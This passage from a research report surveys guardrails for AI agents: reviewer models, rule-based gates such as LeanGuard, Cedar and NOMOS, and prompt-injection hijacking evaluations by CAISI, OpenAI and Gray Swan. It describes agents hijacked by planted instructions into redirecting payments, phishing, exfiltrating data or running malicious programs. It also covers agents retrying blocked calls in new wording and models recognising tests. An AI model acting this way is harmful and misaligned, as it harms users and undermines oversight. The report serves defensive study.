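Ray next tested reviewers on a working agent, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model run locally. Under each condition, the agent went through 949 AgentDojo test cases, or episodes, across all four of the benchmark's settings. The reviewer scored every proposed call before it ran.

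| Guardrail | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 (4.7%) | 0% | 25.4% |
| 3-billion-parameter reviewer, threshold 0.5 | 4 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter reviewer, threshold 0.7 | 30 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |

The first guardrail stopped most of the attacks, but it also blocked most of the agent's work. Its 78% is a share of all calls, forbidden and permitted together, unlike Gemma's 78%. Blocking calls at random, at the same rate in each setting, would have let about 14 attacks succeed if each attack needed a single call and the agent never retried. The reviewer let fewer through, but the amount of blocking probably explains much of the drop in successful attacks.

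The drawback is clearest in the office workspace, which supplied 560 of the 949 episodes. No attack succeeded there even without a guardrail, but the first guardrail blocked 85% of the calls, and the share of completed tasks fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

The lighter guardrail had little downside, but its overall effect across the four settings could be due to chance. In Slack, it clearly reduced attacks, from 25 to 11. The two guardrails differ in both model and threshold, so the comparison does not show that a smaller reviewer is safer.

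The static test predicted these results poorly. On the Slack items, which included only five attacker goals, the 3-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. Yet as a guardrail it cut successful attacks in Slack from 25 to 3. Gemma-2-9B had an AUC of 0.92 on the banking items, but in the running agent its strictest setting blocked 35% of banking calls and reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9. Part of the mismatch may be because the static items were instructions, while the guardrails judged tool calls.

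The choice of agent also limits how far the results apply. The agent completed only a quarter of its tasks even without a guardrail, and few attacks against it succeeded. A stronger agent would complete more tasks, so a guardrail that blocks most calls would prevent more useful work. A stronger agent might also find more ways around a block.

### What an agent does after a block

Logs from an unguarded agent do not show how it reacts to a refusal, because it never received one. For example, two agents might each begin a task with the same forbidden transfer. Without a guardrail, the transfer goes through and their logs are identical. When a guardrail blocks the transfer, the first agent reports the problem to the user, while the second tries up to four more times in different words. If the reviewer has an independent 10% chance of missing each attempt, the chance that the transfer goes through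 is 10% with the first agent and 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, with the second. Ray uses a similar pair of systems to prove that no method based only on unguarded logs and the reviewer's scores can always determine how the guarded agent will perform.

To look for this effect, Ray reran the 389 episodes from the three settings where attacks had worked and compared them one by one. With the stricter guardrail, 34 attacks succeeded only when it was off and 5 succeeded only when it was on. For the lighter one, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking sometimes steers the agent into an attack that would otherwise have failed. However, some of the attacks that succeeded only with a guardrail on may be noise, since the unguarded agent had 45 successful attacks in the first run of these episodes and 38 in the second, with the same settings. Repeated runs of each condition would have separated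 the two explanations.

Ahad and colleagues tested a guardrail called AttriGuard on 14 tasks and tracked how each task ended after a block. When the planted text conflicted with the user's request, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised proposals, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user had asked. AttriGuard also blocked 9 authorised proposals, and in all 9 runs the user did not get the authorised result. The sample is small, but these false blocks did more harm than those in Claude Code's auto mode, where Anthropic says the agent usually has to retry only once.

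Blocking a call can weaken the next check. In the version of AttriGuard that Ahad and colleagues tested, a certain kind of empty result after a block caused the next group of calls to run without the usual review. This happened to 18 calls, two of which produced the outcome the attacker wanted. A small patch fixed this software fault, but testing AttriGuard's verdicts on separate actions would not have found it.

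The information an agent receives with a refusal also matters. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, observed that agents kept repeating blocked calls when the guardrail gave them no way forward. Their system returns the rule that the call broke and suggests a permitted next step, such as checking the distance before booking a flight. GPT-5.4 mini completed 34% of a set of airline tasks correctly in all five attempts without a guardrail, and 61% with this system. The comparison does not separate the effect of the advice from that of the blocking, and it tested whether agents followed company procedures, not whether they resisted attackers.

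A guardrail can also use the history. Ray calculated the best possible policies for an invented two-step task in which the agent makes a second proposal after a block. The second proposal always gets the same score, but it is forbidden 60% of the time if the first had a high score and 2% if the first had a low one. With the risk held at 5%, a guardrail that uses the first score blocks 0.55 permitted proposals per task on average. One that uses only the current score and the step blocks 0.86, and one with a single fixed threshold blocks 1.14.

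Unguarded logs are enough in one case, when a block ends the run. *SafeMCP* (2026) points out that the guarded agent then behaves exactly like the unguarded one up to the block, so a developer can replay old logs to see where the guardrail would have stepped in. Under this design, the email assistant would abandon the whole task at the first false block. At a false-block rate of 5%, it would have a 36% chance of finishing a task of 20 permitted actions, if the errors are independent.

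## Written rules checked before each action: LeanGuard

A rule-based gate always gives the same verdict on the same call in the same circumstances, and a developer can read the rule behind it. A model-based guardrail may give different verdicts on two nearly identical transfers, and nobody can tell by inspecting the model which ones it will miss. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a rule-based gate and proved that its verdicts follow from its rules. In their main test, agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without the gate and none with it. But the gate's verdicts can still be wrong if its rules or facts are wrong, and in a second test it blocked most of the agents' legitimate work.

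### How LeanGuard decides

LeanGuard is written in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. The agent itself never writes Lean. It makes ordinary tool calls, and each one goes through the same steps:

1. The software running the agent intercepts the call before it reaches the tool.
2. An adapter, written for the particular application, takes a snapshot of the application's own records and extracts the facts the rules need, such as who owns an order.
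3. LeanGuard evaluates the rules on the call, these facts and a log of earlier events.
4. If the rules allow the call, LeanGuard logs that the call is about to run, passes it to the tool and then logs the outcome.
5. If the rules do not allow it, the agent receives a refusal, which can name the failed rules and include a hint.

LeanGuard never treats text inside an email or a tool result as fact, so an attacker cannot change the verdict by planting a note that the customer has already approved a payment. The log entry made before the call runs prevents accidental repeats. If the connection fails and nobody knows whether a payment went through, LeanGuard will not let the agent simply send it again.

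A policy contains three kinds of rule. A permit places an action among those the agent may perform, a requirement is a condition that has to hold whenever it applies, and a prohibition blocks the action outright. Let c stand for the proposed call together with the facts and the log, and let p, r and f be the permits, requirements and prohibitions that apply to it. Then

allow(c) ⇔ (p₁(c) ∨ p₂(c) ∨ …) ∧ (r₁(c) ∧ r₂(c) ∧ …) ∧ (¬f₁(c) ∧ ¬f₂(c) ∧ …) ∧ ErrorFree(c)

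LeanGuard allows a call if at least one permit covers it, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies and no rule produces an error. Otherwise the call fails, so a broad permit cannot override an unmet requirement.

The error condition matters most for rules that contain a "not", such as a rule that allows a transfer if the account is not frozen. If the account's record is missing, a carelessly written program might find no sign of a freeze and allow the transfer. LeanGuard treats the missing record as an error and refuses the transfer, which engineers call failing closed.

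Rules can also use the log to test whether something was true at the previous relevant event, has ever happened, or has stayed true since some event. The email assistant's policy P3, which forbids it from sending anything after the user revokes access, is a rule of the last kind. A developer can limit each test to a time window or to events about one customer or order.

Sankar and colleagues give a retail example. A customer wants to swap an item, and a tool result contains a planted instruction to put the price difference on an attacker's gift card. Without the gate, the agent follows the instruction without asking the customer. The table shows how the main retail rules apply to the agent's call.

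| Condition | Call with the attacker's card | Call after asking the customer |
|---|---|---|
| A permit covers the exchange tool | yes | yes |
| The order belongs to this customer | yes | yes |
| The order has been delivered | yes | yes |
| The payment method is on the account | no | yes |
| The customer confirmed this exact exchange | no | yes |
| Verdict | refuse | allow |

The refusal includes a hint to ask the customer for confirmation. The customer then confirms on a screen the agent does not control, and the agent's new call goes through. The confirmation works only once and only for that action with those arguments, so approval for one exchange cannot authorise a second exchange or a different card.

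### What is proved

Sankar and colleagues wrote a separate mathematical definition of each rule's meaning and proved that LeanGuard allows a call only if the call satisfies that definition. This excludes programming errors such as a time window that starts at the wrong event. Lean checks the proofs once, when the developer builds the policy, so they add no work to individual calls. Lean lets programmers write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, but a script rejects any theorem that relies on `sorry`.

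Three conditions have to hold before the theorem says anything about a real deployment.

The gate relies on correct facts, but the proof does not cover the adapter that reads the application's records or the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent. In the experiments, a separate model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded the customer's consent incorrectly. In one kind of error, the recorded approval left out the customer's limit on the payment, and the gate applied its rules correctly to that false record.

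Every consequential call must pass through the gate, because the theorem covers only calls that reach it. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, a study of gates compiled from written policies, point out that this principle, complete mediation, is older than AI agents, as are least privilege and the advice to keep a protection mechanism small enough to verify. Developers therefore need to list every route to a consequential action, including routes that other tools create.

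The rules must also capture what their author meant. Lean cannot check this, because the intention exists only in people's heads or in ordinary-language documents. Sankar and colleagues had a model draft their rules and then corrected them by hand. They accept that the proofs would not catch a mistake made at this stage.

### Customer service with a rulebook

τ²-bench is a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations in which the agent receives a written company policy. Sankar and colleagues turned the parts of its retail, airline and telecom policies that a gate can check into 45 rules. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks once under each condition.

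| | No gate | Gate, bare refusal | Gate, refusal with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that ran | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Episodes flagged by an AI judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The 33 calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 episodes. The true number is probably higher, because the old logs don't show whether the customer had consented. The zeros follow from the design, since the same rules both blocked the calls and defined which calls were forbidden. The zeros confirm that the gate worked as built, but they don't measure safety independently.

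When each refusal came with a reason, task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, which could be chance (p = 0.21). The fall when refusals came without reasons was probably not chance (p = 0.007). Even with reasons, success in retail fell by 7.9 points, while it rose by about 2.5 points in each of the other two areas. One retail rule allowed each order to be modified only once, which was stricter than the benchmark's own policy. This rule contributed to 158 refusals, so its extra strictness may explain some of the fall in retail.

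Giving agents reasons for refusals helped a little. Blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of refused actions that later went through properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Lean can also search for a corrected call and prove that the rules allow it. It found one for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument, usually by sending a refund to the original payment method. Sankar and colleagues ran this search only on recorded refusals, so nobody knows yet how agents would use the corrections.

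LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls across the two guarded conditions, and a schema could have stopped few of them. A call can appear in more than one row below.

| Reason | Calls | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| No authority | 572 | changing an order without the customer's confirmation |
| Invalid invocation | 551 | calling a tool the agent does not have |
| Wrong time | 411 | acting before identifying the customer |
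| Prohibited by policy | 313 | cancelling a non-refundable ticket |
| Wrong state | 157 | returning an order that has not arrived |
| Fault in the adapter | 72 | a price with the wrong precision |

Constrained decoding could have prevented at most the 551 invalid invocations. In 534 of them, the agent tried to use a tool with no permit, nearly always one that belonged to the customer's phone, and in the other 17 the arguments were malformed. Excluding these and the adapter faults, 1,079 well-formed calls still broke a rule. The runs without a gate included 312 invalid invocations, but none of these changed any data, so a schema would have prevented none of the 33 forbidden calls. Those calls came at the wrong time, did not fit the state of the records or broke an outright prohibition.

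The AI judge still flagged 88 guarded episodes, or 6.5%, although LeanGuard had approved every call in them. The judge read the conversation and looked for breaches of the full written policy. In those episodes it objected to 97 calls:

- For 38 calls, LeanGuard had a record of the customer's consent, but the judge did not find consent in the conversation.
- For 22 calls, the verdict depended on facts the judge could not see. For example, it objected to roaming being switched on for a customer whose phone line was recorded as abroad.
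- For 34 calls, LeanGuard had no matching rule, as when an agent transferred a customer to a human too early.
- The other 3 calls only read data.

Some of the flagged calls were fine, some broke parts of the policy that nobody had turned into rules, and some relied on the faulty consent records, so the 6.5% is neither the gate's miss rate nor a set of false alarms. The judge was also one of the five models under test, so it was grading some of its own work.

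### When a gate helps the agent finish its task

A gate can raise task success by blocking forbidden actions that would have spoiled the result. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested this in *Reason Less, Verify More* with four short Python checks on the airline part of τ²-bench. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that breaks company policy. In 78% of observed failures, the final records were wrong but no tool had reported an error.

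With the four checks, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 trials. A repeat with 750 new trials gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this is weaker evidence because nobody repeated that test. In one task, a customer gave false information to get a cancellation. The check used the booking record instead of the customer's claims, and the agent succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with at most one in 16 without the check.

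The checks varied widely in accuracy. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the correct solution to the task. The cancellation check was right all 161 times it blocked a call, but a baggage check was right only 2 times out of 42. Deterministic code can be consistently wrong, so a developer has to measure how often each rule blocks a call it should allow, just as for a model.

Their checks did not help in retail, where success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, though the set of tasks was small and the difference could be chance. The retail tools already reject many forbidden changes, so a gate is mostly redundant. This may also be why LeanGuard improved results slightly in the airline tasks but not in retail.

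Unlike LeanGuard, Reddy and colleagues' system lets a call go ahead if one of its checks crashes. This avoids false blocks, but an attacker who could make a check crash would get through. That is a reasonable choice for studying task success but a poor one for a payment system.

### The cost of a read-only deployment

Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on seven areas of the DTap benchmark, including medicine, travel and finance. DTap tests agents against prompt injection, either in the request itself (direct) or in material the agent reads (indirect). LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. The agents' success rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

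The large loss comes mainly from the permissions the agent had in the test. It could read the customer's own records and public data, but had no authority to change anything and no way to get it, so an agent asked to book a flight had to fail. Success in travel, finance and legal work fell to zero. Of 1,918 harmless tasks that agents completed only without the gate, 992 were medical tasks in which LeanGuard refused to register the patient. Another 810 first failed because the agent lacked authority or approval for a change.

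This set-up also makes the security results look better, because a gate that refuses every change will stop every attack that needs one, whether or not its rules can tell an attack from a genuine request. The telecom results are the most encouraging because those tasks rarely require changes. Success on harmless telecom tasks stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. But the test doesn't show how many attacks would succeed if the agent could also make legitimate bookings and payments. The rates are also approximate, since about 10% of the episodes without the gate and 14% of those with it received no score.

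In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard approved no tool call that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's answers to users, which a gate on tool calls can't control. For example, the agent stated a false bill amount or asked for passport details on a pretext.

LeanGuard also refused 5,792 calls because it could not determine their effects. Nearly half, 2,728, were general shell commands. A rule can check the recipient and amount of a transfer, but the effect of `python tidy.py` depends on the contents of that file and anything it runs. Some financial orders had a milder version of the problem, because an order to buy shares at the market price does not specify the total cost. Refusing such calls is safe, but it would make a programming agent like Claude Code almost useless. Developers of such agents need to limit the effects of commands by other means, such as a sandbox,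 or accept a reviewer that can make mistakes.

### Which policies a gate can enforce

Some policies are beyond any gate, even one with perfect facts. Shawn Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* gives an exact boundary. Ray requires two things of a gate: it must never let a violation happen, and it must never interfere with a sequence of actions that complies with the policy. A gate can do both if and only if the policy meets two conditions:

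- Every violation becomes certain at some definite point, after which no later action can put things right. Computer scientists call this a safety property.
- The gate has enough memory to recognise that point.

One direction of the proof constructs a gate that keeps track of what has happened so far and refuses only an action that would complete a violation. For the other direction, suppose a policy forbids some endless sequence of actions, but every beginning of that sequence could still continue in a way that complies. A gate that never interferes with compliant behaviour has to allow each step, so it allows the whole forbidden sequence.

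Ray's example is the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has to decide at once. Allowing it risks sending money without ever receiving a confirmation, while blocking it may stop a payment that would have been confirmed a minute later. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would solve the problem, but the gate can only allow or block.

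A developer can often require confirmation before payment instead of after it, as LeanGuard's retail rules do for exchanges. This works if the customer confirms. If the confirmation is the supplier's receipt, it can only come after payment, so the developer needs a way to hold or recover the money.

All three of the email assistant's policies are safety properties, and a gate can store enough information to enforce the daily cap and the ban on sending after revocation. For the ban on emailing personal data to strangers, the theorem assumes a check that correctly determines whether a text contains personal data. If a model does this check, the gate can let through personal data that the model misses.

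Rules that use more memory are also harder to check in advance. A developer might want a program that checks whether a set of rules can ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can always answer this if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, because such rules can simulate any computer program. A program can always answer it in a restricted language where counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed limits. That language can still express the daily cap and revocation. To analyse the cap, the program needs to track only one hypothetical recipient, because one recipient over the limit is enough to show that the rule can block an action.

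### Cedar at AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS) faced the same trade-off in a commercial product. Since March 2026, customers of its AgentCore service have been able to place a check between their agents and tools, using rules written in a language called Cedar. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests, which keeps its rules fast to run and possible to analyse.

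Cedar has permits and prohibitions and refuses by default. A prohibition overrides a permit, whatever their order. A rule can combine facts of different reliability. In AWS's example, a discount depends on the customer's tier, which comes from a login token the model cannot alter, and on the order size, which comes from the model's own call. The gateway also hides any tool that the rules would always refuse, so the model does not call it.

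Before the rules take effect, software translates them into formulas and searches for mistakes. It can find a permit that can never apply because it requires a customer to be both Gold and Platinum, or a prohibition that cancels out a permit. It can also compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, an added condition seems to tighten the policy but allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old version would have blocked.

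Plain Cedar cannot enforce a limit on a running total, because it evaluates each request separately. AWS has since added a second language, Dogwood, which AWS's *Policy authoring guide* describes as compatible with Cedar but able to refer to earlier events in the same session. A daily cap across several sessions would still need the total to be stored elsewhere. Dogwood rules can also depend on a score from a model-based guardrail, in which case the guardrail's errors again affect the decision.

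InfoQ (2026) reports that Cedar's automated analysis cannot handle rules about past events, and that these rules can fail when an agent makes several calls at once. Two simultaneous transfers might then both be allowed even though their total exceeds the daily cap, as could also happen with a schema. LeanGuard logs each call before it runs, which is meant to prevent this kind of error. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, developers can run the new rules in a mode that records the results without enforcing them.

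In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that it says can prove that agents stay within their rules. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports the company's view that customers will need to test each rule only once. A proof can cover more cases than any number of tests, but Greenlight's has the same limits as LeanGuard's. AgentCore's gateway is an example of one of these limits, because it checks only the tool calls that developers route through it.

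### From a written policy to a rule

Cedar's analysis can find a rule that contradicts itself, but not one that is consistent but wrong. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, for example, the stated requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the condition in the code is `amount < 500`, so the gate would refuse a refund of exactly $500. Because the code is logically consistent, somebody has to compare it with the stated requirement to find the mistake.

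Yu and colleagues measured how often a model gets such translations wrong. Their system, NOMOS, has a model read a policy document five times and propose rules, keeps those that win a majority, and uses ordinary software to check them against the list of tools. It repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones because they could not have worked as written. One rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have got past the start.

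Another mistake passed these checks. A telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a ban on sending requests while a bill was overdue, almost the reverse. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs. Replaying successful runs takes little effort and can find rules that block too much, but it can't find rules that allow too much.

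On τ²-bench, the resulting gate cut the share of record-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline domain and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The airline policy's wording could mean that each change needs its own confirmation or that one confirmation may cover a batch of changes, so a programmer has to choose a reading. The 66.3% figure is based on the first reading. Under the second, the same agent broke the policy in 36.8% of calls before the gate was added.

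Yu and colleagues also tested NOMOS against prompt injection in AgentDojo's simulated bank. The main rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or had paid before. Attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without the gate, and none of 288 succeeded with it. In 8 of the 288 cases, however, the agent sent an injected payment to someone the user had paid before, which the rule permits. The gate also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill, as it would in a forged one. Success on harmless tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%.

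Stopping attacks interfered with harmless work much more in AgentDojo's Slack tasks. One rule there never fired because it checked a field the tool did not have, and attackers' calls went through in 15 of 105 cases. Yu and colleagues replaced it with a broader rule that checked whether the user had named the target. This stopped the successful attacks, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%, because many of those tasks required it to act on names and links it had found by reading.

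## Testing whether agents can be hijacked before release

Many of the attack success rates so far come from the AgentDojo benchmark. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, showed that scores on this benchmark depend heavily on the testers. The strongest previously known attack hijacked an agent, meaning that the agent carried out the attacker's task, in 11% of cases, while a new attack written for that agent's model succeeded in 81%. Companies now publish much lower figures for their newest models, but those figures also depend on who attacked, how hard they tried and what counted as an attempt.

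### The 2025 evaluation

MeriTalk reported that the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in summer 2025. CAISI, which is part of NIST, describes the test in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The agent ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which was then among the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The agent operated in all four of the benchmark's settings.

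The testers first spent several days fixing faults in the benchmark and adding new attacker goals. These were to make the agent run a program from an untrusted address, send out the user's data in bulk, and email a phishing link to everyone the user had a meeting with. The agent often obeyed in all three cases. The institute released the extended code as NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, so other researchers can run the same tests.

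The testers then wrote new attacks with the UK AI Security Institute. They developed the attacks on a random selection of office tasks and tested them on others they had held back, to guard against attacks that work only on the examples used to write them. The 81% comes from these held-back tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that a real attacker would not need to know much about an agent's setting.

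The model was the same in both measurements, so the 11% mostly measured how well it resisted attacks that were already public. CAISI notes that the upgraded Sonnet resisted those attacks much better than its predecessor, but gives no figure for the predecessor under the new attacks. The upgrade may therefore have improved resistance to attacks in general, or only to familiar ones.

For five of the attackers' goals, repeating an attack also raised the average success rate, from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of success on each attempt, almost 100% would succeed within 25 attempts. The lower figure suggests that some attacks worked nearly every time, while others hardly ever did.

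An average success rate across different goals also hides how much damage each one would do. One of the five goals was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to steal and delete the user's five largest files and then demand a ransom. CAISI argues that data theft shouldn't be ignored just because its success rate is low. Running a malicious program had both a high success rate and severe consequences.

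### What companies and outside testers report now

Developers publish most of their results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports two kinds of prompt injection test. In the first, an automated attacker called GPT-Red placed malicious instructions in content that the agent would read, and Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. In the second, the user tried to override the developer's instructions, and Astra resisted 99.99% of the time.

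These are large improvements, but OpenAI also uses the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the model may do better against this attacker than against one it hasn't encountered in training. OpenAI also tested Astra against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model give help it should refuse. It used a fixed set of prompts and generated half of them with an attacker it had kept out of training. It does not describe a similar split for prompt injection.

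The second test came from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models. It used 1,810 attacks selected from contests in early 2026, covering programming, computer use and other tools. When the attacker had 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. People wrote these attacks before Astra's release, probably against other models, so the 8.5% is more comparable to CAISI's 11% than to its 81%.

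In October, OpenAI published results for another model in the family in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that GPT-6 Sol resisted indirect attacks 97.13% of the time. Its 2.87% failure rate is many times Astra's, even though both are GPT-6 models.

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. Anthropic describes the model's overall resistance as similar to that of two earlier models. Adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the target, had a success rate of 0.41% on programming tasks with 200 attempts per scenario, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to a summary by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's September card for that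 version, reports a further improvement against indirect injection.

PromptArmor, an outside security company, tested Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of attacks on agents doing long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor says this is the only known benchmark on which any attack has worked against the model. A security company has a commercial reason to publicise successful attacks. But if the claim is right, Gemini 4 Carbon resisted every attack in earlier benchmarks, and at least one attack in the new benchmark still succeeded.

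The broadest government-backed evidence comes from a contest that Gray Swan hosted and that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute helped to analyse. CAISI published the findings in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, about a year after its first evaluation. Over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and they succeeded at least once against every model. That is an average of roughly 19,000 attempts per model, so a single success does not mean that a model was easy to hijack. The success rate of attacks differed sharply between models.

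Gray Swan has continued to run its contests. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports prizes of 300,000 dollars for attacks on models from leading companies. The November 2026 contest ranked 24 models, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Attacks succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% against the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These figures include jailbreaks as well as prompt injections, so they do not measure hijacking alone.

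### Why the figures cannot be compared directly

| Model | Attacks | Success rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | OpenAI's automated attacker | 0.21% | average per query |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests | 8.5% | at least one success in 15 attempts |
| Anthropic's June 2026 model (Digital Applied) | adaptive attacks on programming tasks | 0.41% | test with 200 attempts per scenario |
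| 24 models (Gray Swan) | contest entries, including jailbreaks | 0.3% to 11.4% | per attempt |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | new attacks written for the model | 81% | single attempt |

The first two rows describe the same model in the same document, but the second figure is 40 times the first. Part of the gap comes from repetition: if 15 attempts are independent, an average success rate of about 0.6% per attempt gives an 8.5% chance that at least one succeeds. That rate is still nearly three times 0.21%, and differences in the attacks, tasks and safeguards could account for the rest. A buyer who compared OpenAI's 0.21% with Anthropic's 0.41% would therefore be comparing the tests at least as much as the models.

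The meaning of a hijacking rate can depend on how many attempts it covers. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts worked, the model is very hard to hijack. If it is the share of single attempts that worked, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed in about 56% of scenarios.

Companies also choose the tasks, what counts as success and which safeguards are on. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks without its production safeguards, but kept safeguards on for the Gray Swan test. Even one company's figures are hard to compare over time. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its datasets and grading change. It has also dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models score almost perfectly on them. Two Gray Swan results may not come from the same test either, since its tracker now uses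 version 2.0 of its indirect injection benchmark.

### What a clean result means

Suppose a tester runs n trials and sees no failures. If the trials are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no failures in 500 trials, the bound is 3/500, or 0.6%. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.6% would pass all 500 trials about one time in twenty. Over 10,000 similar exposures, that rate would produce about 60 failures on average. Lowering the bound to one failure in 10,000 would require about 30,000 trials without a failure.

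The auto mode test had no successes in 720 attempts, which gives a bound of about 0.4%. But those attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If an attack that fails once against a given agent nearly always fails again, the repeats add little evidence. The test is then closer to 72 independent trials, which gives a bound of about 4%.

Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, contrasts this result with the researcher's attack on auto mode that later worked in most attempts. Both bounds were calculated correctly, but they applied only to attacks like those in the test and were far too low for this one.

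In one test from OpenAI's Astra card, an agent found a simulated message board with instructions to do things such as disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI updated it to stress that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

### Why the bound fails against an attacker who adapts

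Let s(a) be the probability that attack a succeeds. A test that draws its attacks at random from a collection D estimates their average success rate:

average = E[s(a)], for a drawn from D

The 3/n bound limits this average. An attacker wants the single attack with the highest s(a), which can be close to 1 even when the average is tiny. The best attack may also lie outside D.

For example, suppose an attacker could send the email assistant any of 10,000 messages, and ten of them always work. The average success rate is 0.1%. A tester who tries 500 messages at random has about a 60% chance of seeing no attack succeed, and in that case would correctly report an upper bound of 0.6% on the average success rate. But an attacker who finds one of the ten messages can reuse it and succeed every time.

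Finding such a message by blind guessing would take hundreds of attempts, but attackers can learn from each failure. CAISI found families of attacks that often worked across different models and scenarios, so someone could develop an attack on one agent and then try it on another. The second agent's owner would not see the failed attempts on the first.

Running the same attacks more times does not solve this. It would have given CAISI's testers a more precise estimate of the 11% success rate, but it would not have revealed the 81%. A better test lets the attacker adapt to the target and reports the attacker's effort along with the result, such as the number of attempts, the working time or the prize money. Even then, the strongest attack found shows only the minimum an attacker can achieve, because someone with more time, or more to gain from a theft than from a contest prize, may find a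 stronger one.

### What changes between the test and the deployment

A developer who installs the tested model also changes much of what surrounded it in the test:

- **Tools.** CAISI had to give its agent a command line before it could test whether an attacker could make it run a malicious program. A result for an assistant with only email and a calendar gives no rate for the same assistant with a command line.
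- **Permissions.** A hijacked assistant that can pay at most 500 dollars a day does less harm than one with full access to the account, even if attacks succeed equally often.
- **Data.** Real inboxes and files contain attachments, long threads and material from many strangers. PromptArmor's result for Gemini 4 Carbon suggests that longer, more realistic work can expose weaknesses that simpler tests miss.
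- **Prompts.** OpenAI gives its deployed agents a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. In workplace tests with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, this cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. A developer who leaves the policy out, or writes a weaker one, should expect different results.
- **Model version.** OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released. Anthropic applied its June test results for Mythos 5 to Fable 5 as well. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the current pair as one underlying model, with Fable carrying extra cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

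The model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, and Anthropic's audits suggest that models are recognising tests more often (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

Some of these changes make a deployment safer than the test. If a gate blocks every payment to an unknown account, an attacker may hijack the model 81% of the time and still be unable to send money to a new account. A test score alone therefore does not show whether a deployment is secure.

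### Ranking models and finding faults

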